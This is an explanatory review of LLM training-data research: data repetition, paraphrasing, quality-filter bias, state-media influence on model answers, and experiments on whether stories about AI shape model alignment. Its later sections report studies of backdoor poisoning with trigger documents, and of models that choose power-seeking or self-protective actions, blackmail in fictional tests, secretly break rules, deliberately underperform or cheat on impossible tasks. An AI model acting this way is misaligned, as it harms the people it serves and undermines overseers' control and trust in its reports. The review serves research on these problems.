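The team also trained models on solutions with the wrong final answer. After 16 passes, these models scored 29.3% on GPQA and 40.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 23.4% and 37.3% for models trained on correct solutions. On AIME 2025 they were about a point behind. This suggests that the models were learning how to work through a long problem more than the content of any solution. Alternatively, the researchers say, the wrong solutions may have been more instructive because they came from harder problems.

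Kopiczko and colleagues do not claim to know why repetition helped, but two differences from pretraining stand out. One is what the model has to learn. In pretraining it learns a vast number of separate facts, so repeating a page means leaving out another page with different facts. Fine-tuning on worked solutions teaches one way of behaving to a model that already has most of the knowledge it needs, and a few hundred examples may be enough to demonstrate that behavior.

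The studies also differ in what they measure. In fine-tuning too, the loss on new examples kept rising as the model memorised its training set. A pretraining study would have counted this as damage, but the model's answers improved. Studies that measure only loss may therefore overstate the harm of repetition for some purposes, particularly teaching a model a habit.

The result has limits. A smaller model with 4 billion parameters did best after eight passes, at 29.1%, and fell to 12.4% after 128. New examples also still helped when there was enough computation to train on them. In a separate test with solutions from a good teacher model, quadrupling the updates raised the best share of problems solved in at least one attempt from 55.0% to 66.6%. The budget of 51,200 single-example updates is also small compared with commercial post-training, which can use millions of examples. A single pass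 over a much larger set might also teach a model to finish its answers.

### Saying the same thing in other words

If repetition causes trouble because a model memorizes the wording, a developer could have another language model reword the text before each pass. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this at Meta in *Recycling the Web*. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model identify each web page's purpose and write an improved version, then kept the best tenth of the results.

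One set of models was trained on four passes over high-quality web text. Another set had the same training budget, split between that text and an equal amount of rewritten text, for about two passes over each. Adding the rewritten text raised scores on 22 tasks from 28.9 to 29.9 at 1 billion parameters and from 42.0 to 44.5 at 7 billion, on a scale where guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100. Doubling the amount of original text instead helped slightly less, giving 29.4 and 42.5. Training on rewritten text alone gave worse results than training on the original, scoring 27.0 at the smaller size.

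About 82% of the rewritten text came from pages that the quality filter would otherwise have discarded, so most of it added new content. These gains therefore do not show that rewording can replace repetition. A closer test combined the high-quality pages with another project's textbook-like restatements of knowledge from pages of similar quality. This raised the score by only 0.6 points at 1 billion parameters and 0.2 at 3 billion.

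The benefit may also shrink as models improve. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) compared the parameter changes that different texts would cause in a model. In small models, two texts caused similar changes if they shared many words. In more capable models, they did so if they had the same meaning, even in different words, so a paraphrase increasingly acts like another copy. Limiting the number of unique documents raised the loss only slightly in small models but rapidly in larger ones.

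For teaching facts, variety still seems useful. In FictionalQA, models learned more from articles and posts in several styles than from fact sheets that listed the details of each event. However, the training set had only about 66 fact sheets, so the models saw them many more times than the articles, and the number of passes may have contributed to the difference along with the style.

Rewording should at least reduce verbatim recitation, because no single wording occurs often enough for the model to store it. It does not avoid the other problems, because the new versions still displace other text and repeat the same content. Any mistake in the original can also appear in every version, and a model trained on ten phrasings of a mistake may learn it better than one trained on the same sentence ten times.

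## Favouring chosen sources: quality weighting and repeated state media

Training a model on the same text two or three times does little harm, so developers can favour some sources by repeating them. They have mostly favoured encyclopaedias, books and popular web pages, because they expect well-edited text to teach a model more. This choice also determines whose writing the model learns from. Developers don't fully control how much weight each source gets, because governments and publishers affect how often a text appears on the web.

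### The weights in GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, lists the model's training sources and their sampling weights. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. Wikipedia had only 3 billion tokens but a weight of 3%, and training went through it 3.4 times. The WebText2 collection had 19 billion tokens and a weight of 22%. The paper lists 2.9 passes through it, although its size and weight imply about 3.5. Together, the two sources supplied a quarter of the training tokens, leaving 225 billion for everything else. That included a web crawl of nearly a trillion words, so most of the crawl can't have been used even once. OpenAI deliberately set the weights out of proportion to the sources' sizes, accepting a little overfitting in return for better training text.

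WebText2 gives an idea of what OpenAI meant by better text. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), it contained pages linked on the forum Reddit, if the link had earned at least three points of "karma" from other users. OpenAI treated the points as a sign that people found a page interesting or useful. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) cite 2016 figures in which 71% of Reddit's users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29. They also found that, in an open copy of the original WebText, 1% of the web domains supplied 75% of the documents, and the BBC and the Guardian supplied the most.

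Other developers chose their weights by experiment. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that the makers of a model called Gopher trained models on seven mixtures and compared how well they predicted four collections of test text. They chose a mixture with 30% books and 10% news. One test collection came from Wikipedia and another from novels, so the tests already favoured edited prose.

*GLaM* (2021) also sets weights using a small model, while aiming to avoid over-sampling small sources such as Wikipedia. It still gives Wikipedia's 3 billion tokens a weight of 6%, enough for a full pass through them every 50 billion tokens of training.

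### From favoured sources to favoured pages

Developers use a quality classifier to extend their preference for certain sources to the rest of the web. They train it to tell random web pages from a reference collection, such as Wikipedia and books. They then keep the pages that most resemble the reference collection, or sample them more often.

GPT-3's classifier added up a weight for each word in a page and turned the total into an estimated probability that the page came from a reference collection. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description. They trained it on 240 million words of reference text, in equal parts from Wikipedia, books and the open copy of WebText, and 240 million words from a web crawl. Their version correctly identified which of the two sources new text came from 91.7% of the time. The probability is usually called a quality score, although nobody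 had labelled any page as good or bad.

Current open recipes use the same design with different reference texts. The recipe that Nguyen and colleagues built on starts with web pages that have passed simple rules on length and repetition. Its classifier was trained on machine-written examples of instructions and answers, and on popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. The recipe keeps the 10% of pages that the classifier scores highest.

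Developers also still weight their sources. *NeoMME* (2026), a multilingual model that represents text and images for tasks such as search, draws on 58 text datasets. It gives a weight of 16.8% to FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational pages that Rathi and Radford used, and 7.3% to the high-quality part of another filtered crawl. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English and French models, changed the weights during training. General web text made up 70% to 80% of the early mixtures, and later mixtures contained more text that was selected, machine-written or instruction-like.

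### Whose writing the filters prefer

Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of GPT-3's filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers to find out whose writing it favoured. The articles are all in one genre, and each school's location links them to census data. The researchers then fitted a formula to the filter's average scores for 968 schools. Larger schools, urban schools, and schools in areas with more graduates and more expensive homes scored higher.

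Each effect was modest. Doubling local home values raised the average score by one percentage point, and so did a 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees. But the effects add up. The formula puts a school in a fully urban area, where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, about 12.6 points ahead of a school of the same size and type in a fully rural area, where the figures are 15% and $100,000. However, all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and the sample included only schools that used one particular website template.

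An article's subject affected its score more than the school's neighbourhood did. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five points. The comparison of schools averaged the scores of all their articles, so some of the gap between schools may reflect what students wrote about rather than how they wrote.

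The filter's scores also differed from other measures of quality. It scored articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets about equally. The essay question predicted its scores for English language exam essays far better than the examiners' grades did. It scored Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays lower than amateur fan fiction.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. It compared ten filters that developers had used to select high-quality or English text. In one test, the researchers kept only each filter's top-scoring tenth of pages. A filter that scored all groups alike would keep about 10% of each group's pages. The classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages kept 43% of those by game developers and 32% of those from news and media sites. When the researchers instead removed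 the lowest-scoring tenth, the same classifier discarded 31% of the pages by home inspectors. A classifier trained on Wikipedia favoured pages by sopranos and composers over those by wedding planners and dental assistants.

Contrary to expectations, most filters preferred individuals' pages to those of organisations, and the researchers found no significant link between a country's scores and its national income. But filters meant to keep only English text disadvantaged Asia. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe, partly because many Asian pages mix English with another language. Developers can find these preferences only by testing the filters, whereas they can read the list of blocked words that stripped much African American English from C4.

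Both studies describe the text that filters select, but neither trained a language model on it, so they don't show that a filtered model serves a rural student or a wedding planner worse. Such an effect is plausible, because Welbl and colleagues found that toxicity filtering made their models worse at predicting minority dialects. But a large corpus may still contain enough text from a disfavoured group for a model to learn that group's style and interests.

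### What quality selection gains

Developers keep using quality filters because they usually improve test scores. Nguyen and colleagues' experiments give a controlled measure of how much stricter selection helps, although they did not include a model trained on wholly unselected text. The scores below use the same 22 tasks and scale as their rewriting experiments, with guessing at 0:

| Training text | Passes | Score, 1 billion parameters | Score, 3 billion parameters |
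|---|---|---|---|
| Best 10% of a pool of web pages | 4 | 28.9 | 36.2 |
| Best 20% of the same pool | 2 | 28.2 | 36.3 |
| Best 10% of a pool twice as large | 2 | 29.4 | 36.9 |
| Best 20% of a pool twice as large | 1 | 29.1 | 36.0 |
| Best 10% of the first pool, chosen by another classifier | 4 | 27.7 | 35.3 |

The second and third rows give the fairest comparison, because the models were trained on equal amounts of distinct text, repeated the same number of times. Stricter selection raised the score by 1.2 points at the smaller size and 0.6 at the larger. In the first two rows the pool was fixed, so stricter selection also meant more repetition, and the gain shrank to 0.7 points at the smaller size and disappeared at the larger.

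The full pool had already passed basic filters, so a comparison with raw web text would probably show a larger benefit. The choice of classifier mattered about as much as its strictness. Two classifiers that each kept a tenth of the same pool gave scores that differed by 1.2 and 0.9 points. A developer could try several reference collections and reject any that lower performance too much. But these 22 tasks test general knowledge and reasoning, so they would not reveal a loss of understanding of rural life or of English as people write it in Asia.

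### Emphasis that no developer chose

If many websites copy the same article, a model trains on it many times even when the developer gives every page equal weight. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined this kind of repetition in Chinese text. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes officially approved material. They call both state-coordinated media.

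The researchers searched for this writing in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus of web pages. A web page usually surrounds an article with menus and advertisements, so they looked for shared wording rather than exact copies. They cut every text into overlapping runs of five words and calculated a similarity. If no run occurs twice within a text, the formula is:

similarity = runs in both texts / √(runs in the first text × runs in the second)

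They counted a similarity of 0.2 or more as a match. Two texts of equal length reach 0.2 if they share a fifth of their runs. A page that contains an entire article reaches 0.2 if the page is no more than 25 times as long as the article. People who compared matched pairs generally suspected copying.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Matches were much more common on political subjects. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or institutions, between 3.3% and 24% matched, while the rates for football and the weather were close to the overall figure. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the state's wording had reached the corpus through other websites.

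A count of official websites therefore misses most of this material. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) identified state media by web address in two other public corpora, FineWeb and FineWeb-2, and found that it supplied only 0.2% of Chinese pages. That is close to 12% of 1.64%, but the agreement may be a coincidence because the corpora and lists of websites differ.

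State media's share of pages is much higher in languages with little text online. State media supplied 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur and 7.8% of those in Belarusian. Government-controlled outlets published nearly three-fifths of these state media pages. State media pages are not necessarily propaganda, because Li and colleagues also count public broadcasters with editorial independence, which supplied all of the state media pages in Māori and Scottish Gaelic.

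The makers of these corpora removed duplicates within each web crawl but not between crawls, so copies accumulate. Li and colleagues found 118 million state media articles, and removing duplicates across the whole corpus would leave 58 million. One pass of training over the corpus therefore includes each distinct article about twice on average.

Publishers also change the balance of sources when they withdraw their pages. Among state media pages in English, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the latest rise came from independent broadcasters blocking the software that collects web pages. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%, so the share from controlled outlets hardly changed, going from about 0.14% to 0.18%, while independent outlets mostly disappeared from the corpus. Li and colleagues applied each outlet's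 2025 classification to every year, which overstates past control for some outlets. With classifications from 2022, the rise was from 33% to 82%.

Quality filters are unlikely to correct this. State media articles are formal and edited, much like the news that many classifiers score highly, and Gururangan and colleagues' filter could not distinguish reliable from unreliable news.

### What further training changed

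Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had been trained on state-coordinated text. They selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of it, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase, and checked whether it produced nearly the same ending. OpenAI and Anthropic models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The models were probably trained on the phrases, but the test doesn't show that this affected the opinions they express.

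That required changing a model's training data. The researchers took Llama 2, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters and very little Chinese in its training data, and trained copies of it further, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents. The first contained government-scripted news. The second contained other news from state-controlled media, matched to the first by subject, year and length. The third was a random selection of Chinese web pages without state-coordinated text. The researchers then gave every copy the same question-answering training in English.

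The researchers asked each copy 144 questions about Chinese politics, in Chinese, and had GPT-4o judge whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to China's government. A rate of 50% would mean no change. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the copy gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. All three sets raised the rate, but scripted news raised it most. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on random web pages answered yes, but the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called China a democracy.

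The copies differed only in their training documents, so this step in the research shows that the documents caused the differences between them. The comparison with matched news also rules out the possibility that any Chinese reporting on the same events would have had as strong an effect. The measure counts how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, so the 80% figure could reflect many small changes.

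The experiment is less informative about commercial models. The state's articles came last in training, and later text tends to affect a model more. They also made up all of the additional text, whereas in CulturaX they are mixed with 60 times as many other Chinese documents. Waight and colleagues call the result a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

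The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in Japanese and Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese. It also appeared in English. If state media had influenced commercial models in the same way, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

### Comparing answers across languages

Waight and colleagues tested this prediction by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language. On 70 questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. On questions about other subjects, the rate was 52.8%, which was no different from chance.

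With language models as judges, the rate ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. Results were similar for questions from real users. These audits used models from 2023 and 2024, but the researchers report that they replicated the results with the newest models available in 2026.

The comparison shows that the language of a question affects the answer, because only the language changed, but it does not show why. Ordinary Chinese writers may be more favourable to their government than English-speaking writers are, and companies may also have trained their models differently in the two languages. In the Llama experiment, even random Chinese web pages made the model somewhat more favourable, which supports the first explanation for at least part of the difference.

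The last comparison covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, which gives one government an unusually strong influence on the text available in that language. For countries with less press freedom, the models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. The pattern held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English, and when they used other measures of press freedom. It did not appear for questions about the United States or China, so the models' answers in the local languages were not simply more positive about every country.

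This result is correlational. Countries with a free press also differ from those without one in wealth, political culture and how much text they put online, and any of these could affect a model's answers. Censorship could produce the same pattern without any repeated articles, by removing criticism before a web crawler can collect it. A government can therefore influence a corpus it doesn't own both by keeping some text out and by emphasising other text.

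Waight and colleagues believe this influence has so far been unintentional, but expect governments to see an opportunity in it. In August, Wang (2026) reported in *El régimen chino quiere moldear a su medida los modelos* that Beijing had launched a plan to produce and export high-quality training data.

### Share of the corpus or number of documents

A developer who wants to limit such influence needs to know whether it depends on a text's share of the corpus or on how many times the text appears. Adding other text dilutes the influence only if it depends on share.

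The best evidence that the number of documents matters more than their share of the corpus comes from research on sabotage. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested planted documents that teach a model to misbehave when a prompt contains a particular trigger. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. About the same number of planted documents was enough at every size, even though they made up a much smaller share of the largest corpus, which was 43 times the size of the smallest.

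A general opinion probably works differently because a corpus contains competing text about it. Suppose a model learned exactly how often each continuation follows a given context:

probability = examples of the continuation / all examples of the context

Only the planted documents contain a rare trigger, so the probability of the planted response to it is 1 however much other text the corpus contains, provided the model has seen enough examples to learn the connection. By contrast, if 300 documents praise a minister and 700 criticise her, the probability of praise is 30%. If the corpus grows to include 7,000 critical documents but still only 300 favourable ones, that probability falls to about 4%.

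Real models don't learn frequencies this exactly, but the example suggests that an opinion's influence depends on its share of the text on the same subject and in the same language. State-coordinated wording in 1.64% of all Chinese documents may have little effect on a model's answers about football. It may affect answers about a Chinese leader more, because its share of the text on that subject can be more than ten times higher. In a language such as Uyghur, a few outlets may supply much of the training text on any subject.

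*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) also suggests that a text's share of the training data matters. The study mixed a small set of fact-rich text with ordinary web pages in different proportions, and found that this can cause abrupt jumps in how much a model learns. A text's influence may therefore not rise smoothly with its share.

None of these experiments settles the question for opinions. Souly and colleagues studied triggers, and Waight's team added more state articles without mixing in competing text. A direct test would keep the number of state articles fixed, vary the amount of other writing on the same subjects, and measure the model's answers.

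More independent reporting in the same language should dilute a government's view of its leaders, but it would do nothing about a planted trigger. Removing duplicates across crawls should reduce accidental repetition of both kinds of text. Blocking official websites would achieve much less, because 88% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from outside the known government and news sites.

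## Stories about AI: leaving them out or adding more

Training a model on a government's account of itself can make the model more favourable to that government. Some researchers suspect that text about AI similarly affects how models behave. The web is full of novels, film summaries, news reports and research papers about AI systems that deceive people, seize power or refuse to be switched off. A model trained on many such accounts may learn to predict that AI systems behave this way, and then do the same when a developer tells it to act as one. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against what a model's developers and users intend.

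### How accounts of AI could shape a model

In pretraining, a model learns to predict how different kinds of characters speak and act. A developer then tells it that it is an AI assistant, so it predicts what an AI assistant would do, partly from what its corpus said about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, call the resulting mixture of good and bad behaviour the model's alignment prior. A simplified way to write it is:

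chance of bad behaviour = sum over characters of (weight of the character × chance that this character behaves badly)

Suppose a pretrained model gives a weight of 40% to a treacherous AI character that behaves badly 90% of the time, and 60% to a trustworthy one that behaves badly 5% of the time. The model then behaves badly 39% of the time. If post-training cuts the treacherous character's weight to 10%, the model behaves badly 13.5% of the time. But a situation that looks more like a thriller than anything in post-training could raise that weight again. Changing the corpus might help by making the treacherous character less prominent from the start.

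Some evidence that models learn such characters comes from emergent misalignment, a related problem in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites Anthropic experiments in which a model learned to cheat for rewards and then misbehaved more widely. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers also trained the model on documents that broke the link between cheating and bad character.

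Several results would count against the hypothesis. Changing the material about AI in a corpus might not change the model's behaviour. Accounts of good and bad AI might have the same effect, which would mean that only the topic of the accounts matters, not how the AI in them behaves. The effect might also appear only on questions that closely resemble the added documents, in which case the model has learned some answers rather than a character. Even a real effect would matter little if ordinary post-training removed it.

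### Removing and adding in one experiment

*Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice's team, tested both leaving out stories about AI and adding more, using the same kind of model. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for its 2026 meeting. The team closely followed the Deep Ignorance recipe, with the same model size (6.9 billion parameters) and amount of text, and reused that project's unfiltered pretrained model as its baseline. Training each new model from start to finish cost about $35,000.

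The team filtered documents using a list of words and rules. The filter removed any document that named a fictional rogue computer, an AI company or an AI safety organisation, used a general AI term such as "transformer", or combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "kills" or "dangerous". It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining documents and 7.88% of the midtraining documents, which the team replaced by sampling again from the rest. The team wanted to miss as few relevant documents as possible, so they accepted wrongly removing many others. One was a news report on a public discussion of military ethics, and the word "transformer" presumably also led the filter to remove pages about electrical equipment.

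To study the effect of adding more stories about AI, the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 write a test of 4,174 questions based on texts on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which would help the AI gain power, avoid oversight or protect itself. For 2,671 of the questions, other language models then wrote documents about AI systems in similar situations, in the form of news articles, research papers, lectures, science fiction and film summaries. Each of these questions had about 2,800 documents in which the AI behaved well and about as many in which it behaved badly. The other 1,503 questions, based on a textbook, had no matching documents.

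Two models trained on the unfiltered corpus plus 5.5 billion tokens of these documents, either all good or all bad, spread through pretraining and midtraining. The documents added about 1% to the length of training, so they displaced nothing. Other versions received only about 0.5 billion tokens of documents, either during midtraining or in a short extra stage after it. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The last two columns give results after post-training, first with no general instruction and then with an instruction to be "helpful, honest, and harmless":

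| Training data | Matched questions, before post-training | Unmatched questions, before | Matched questions, after | Matched, after, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| AI discussion removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Bad examples throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Bad examples in midtraining | 67.2% | 59.8% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
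| Bad examples after midtraining | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% | 42.6% |
| Good examples throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Good examples in midtraining | 6.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Good examples after midtraining | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| AI discussion removed, good examples throughout | 4.2% | 4.0% | 15.6% | 7.3% |

The results measured before post-training mostly support the hypothesis. Removing discussion of AI lowered the rate of bad choices by 14 points, and adding good examples lowered it by 36. Bad examples raised it by 6 points when they appeared throughout training and by 29 when they came last.

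A model that guesses would choose the bad action 50% of the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% doesn't show a strong inclination either way. That score could partly reflect a tendency to choose by position, which was stronger in the unfiltered model than in any other. Because the team asked every question with the options in both orders, such a tendency pulls a model's score towards 50%. But the unfiltered model would have to answer by position about three-quarters of the time to explain the whole gap between 31% and 45%. For most prompts, the models chose the first option between 40% and 60% of the time, so position probably explains only part of the gap. The clearest evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment is therefore the 67% and 74% after late training on bad examples, which guessing can't produce.

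### After post-training and harmless fine-tuning

All the models then had the same post-training, with about two million example conversations followed by DPO on pairs of better and worse answers. The advantage of filtering shrank from 14 points to 4, or to 6 with the instruction to be harmless. The advantage of good examples throughout training also shrank, but it was still 22 points without the instruction and 24 with it.

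Post-training made the models trained on good examples slightly or considerably worse. The one whose earlier training ended with good examples went from 0.9% to 15.2%. Tice and colleagues suspect a mismatch in subject matter, because the safety examples in their post-training were mostly about toxic text and dangerous requests rather than deception or power-seeking by an AI.

After post-training, the model trained on bad examples throughout chose the bad action less often than the unfiltered model did, 27% of the time against 35%. The researchers suggest that early training on bad behaviour made it easier for post-training to suppress, as in the experiments with 4chan posts. Adding bad examples late raised the rate to about 45%, even after post-training. The timing of the bad examples therefore matters, though the team trained only one model for each condition and has no firm explanation.

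To see whether the differences would last, the researchers fine-tuned the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. Each model stayed near its level at the end of post-training, although other researchers had earlier predicted that such training would push models back towards what they had learned in pretraining. This is reassuring for a developer who wants to improve a model's programming, but the team did not test fine-tuning intended to make a model misbehave.

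The models trained with good examples scored somewhat lower on general ability. Across seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions, the unfiltered model averaged 49% and the filtered one 48%. The model with good examples throughout averaged 45%, and the two with late examples averaged 47%. On a test of everyday physical reasoning where guessing scores 50%, the score fell from 66% to 55% with good examples throughout. But when the team added the same documents to the filtered corpus, the score stayed at 66%, so the drop may be due to chance differences between training runs. The paper describes scores on MMLU, a broad academic test, as largely unchanged, but in its results they fell from 53% to 47% in both models with late examples.

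For comparison, the team gave the same questions to Olmo 3 7B, the Allen Institute's finished model of similar size. Without an instruction, it chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, about as often as the best models in the experiment, although the Allen Institute had not trained it on these documents. It had about ten times as much training text as the experiment's models and an additional stage of reinforcement learning, so good examples may be one of several ways to reach such a score.

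### Was adding more effective than leaving out?

Tice and colleagues conclude that adding good examples works much better than filtering out discussion of AI, and that filtering adds little once the good examples are included. Combining the two lowered the rate of bad choices from 9% to 4% before post-training, but made no clear difference after it.

The comparison is biased towards adding documents, though, because the filter removed discussion of AI in general, whereas the added documents covered the specific situations in the test, with about two million tokens for each matched question. On the unmatched questions, which are a fairer test, the good examples still lowered the rate by 34 points, compared with 18 for filtering. But the same language model wrote those questions in the same format and on similar themes.

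The team's experiments with fiction suggest how much this closeness matters. In one, they rewrote public-domain novels to include a kind and dependable AI, giving Huckleberry Finn an AI companion, for instance. In another, they wrote stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Each collection made up 1% to 2% of midtraining, and the novels came to 881 million tokens, more than the documents written for the test. Both collections did much worse than those documents. The researchers note that most of a novel is plot and scenery, and that a small model may fail to connect a low-stakes adventure with a decision about deceiving its developer. They also accept that their documents could have worked mainly because they resembled the test.

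Filtering out text about AI may have the same weakness that the studies of toxic text found. Many of the good documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and explains why it rejects it. A model trained on almost no text about AI sees neither the harmful option nor the reasons for rejecting it. Before post-training, the filtered model's answers to personality questions were close to random, and the team suspects that it had learned little about how an AI should behave.

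### OpenAI's test with a reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an attempt to reproduce the effect in a larger model and on more realistic tests. The researchers made three copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice's good documents, or about 340 million tokens, and another on the same amount of bad ones. The third copy did not get this training.

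All three models then learned to reason at length through worked examples and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and question answering. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden or exaggerated the documents' effect. The finished models did about equally well on science and programming tests.

On Tice's questions, the model with good examples behaved best and the one with bad examples worst, as expected, but the differences were smaller than Tice had found. They were smaller still on the unmatched questions. All three models also behaved well much more often than Tice's had, which left less room for a difference.

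OpenAI next used seven chat-based tests. These covered the company's rules for its models, deception in situations drawn from real ChatGPT conversations, harmful advice, and scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or weaken human oversight. The model trained with good examples and the one trained with bad examples scored about the same on five of the tests. The model with good examples did better on the blackmail test, and the model with bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being in difficult decisions.

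In the last group of tests, the models acted as agents. In some, they could secretly break rules or do deliberately poor work. In others, they were given impossible programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. On average, the three models' scores did not differ significantly. The model with good examples did best on two of these tests and worst on another.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
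|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
| Documents per condition | 5.5 billion tokens, or 0.5 billion if added late | 0.34 billion tokens |
| Stage | Throughout training, in midtraining or just after it | Between pretraining and reasoning training |
| Other text in the same stage | Yes | No |
| Post-training | Example conversations and DPO, with some safety training | Worked examples and reinforcement learning, with no safety training |
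| Main tests | Questions with two options | The same questions, plus chat and agent tests |
| Result close to the documents | Large effect, smaller after post-training | Small effect in the expected direction |
| Result further away | Little effect on general personality | No consistent effect |

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found an effect on questions close to the documents. OpenAI found no effect on agent tests, but Tice's small models could not do those tests. Developers care most about how a model behaves in situations the documents don't cover, and OpenAI's results are better evidence about that. They count against the hope that a model will learn a generally good character from this kind of document.

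### Why the effect might have faded

OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made the subject of AI misbehaviour more prominent, however the AI in them behaved. Reinforcement learning could then teach good behaviour more efficiently, because the model already represented the difference between good and bad. This would explain why both sets of documents gave chat scores at least as high as those of the copy trained without them, and it fits Tice's odd result for bad examples throughout training. It doesn't explain why the bad examples Tice's team added late continued to do harm, or why neither set helped in OpenAI's agent tests.

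The models may also have become better at recognising tests. Many of the documents describe an AI that faces a dramatic choice, and a model familiar with such scenes might behave well only when it detects one. The two chat tests with the largest improvements used artificial scenarios, which fits this explanation, but the agent tests were also artificial and showed no improvement. OpenAI did not measure whether its models recognised the tests, and recommends that future studies do so.

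A third possibility is that 340 million tokens were too few. Tice's team got large effects from not many more, about 500 million, but used a smaller model and different post-training. OpenAI's model also learned something from its documents, which had a measurable effect on the most closely related questions. Timing may matter too. Among Tice's finished models, good examples throughout training worked better than good examples in midtraining (13% against 24%), but the short extra stage after midtraining did nearly as well with far less text. OpenAI says it remains interested in other kinds of documents, including descriptions of the values a developer wants a model to have.

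### Explaining the intended values

Anthropic reported better results with such documents in May 2026. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the company's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests. They concluded that safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, so a model acting as an agent fell back on what it had learned about AI in pretraining. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits the idea of a second, less trustworthy character.

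The researchers trained a model on 14 million tokens of invented stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. The stories were not about blackmail or the other test scenarios, but training on them significantly reduced misbehaviour. A larger collection that combined stories with documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and Anthropic reports that such gains lasted through reinforcement learning.

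This seems to contradict Tice's poor results with fiction, but Anthropic used much more capable models, which may be better at applying the point of a story to a new situation, and its stories expressed one consistent set of values. Training on conversations in which Claude gives careful advice on other people's ethical problems was more efficient than training on stories. Only 3 million tokens of such conversations lowered misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4 from 22% to about 1%, averaged over three tests.

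*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such documents can influence which motive a model learns from examples of good behaviour, since the examples often fit several. A model trained to prefer cream cheese to Brie, for instance, might learn to favour cheap food, American food or just cream cheese. The researchers gave two copies of a model documents that explained the same preferences differently, one by affordability and the other by attachment to America. They then fine-tuned both on identical conversations about cheese. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions.

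They used the same method to teach two open-weight models of 32 billion parameters how to think about being replaced. In tests where an AI agent could harm people to protect itself, documents followed by example conversations lowered the rate of bad behaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Without the documents, example conversations with written-out reasoning lowered it only to 48% and 14%. With enough of these examples, though, the second model did as well as it had with the documents. The main benefit of the documents may therefore be that a developer needs fewer examples.

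In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how well the effect holds up when the examples are imperfect. They invented a game in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both approaches gave the same answer. When the approaches later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

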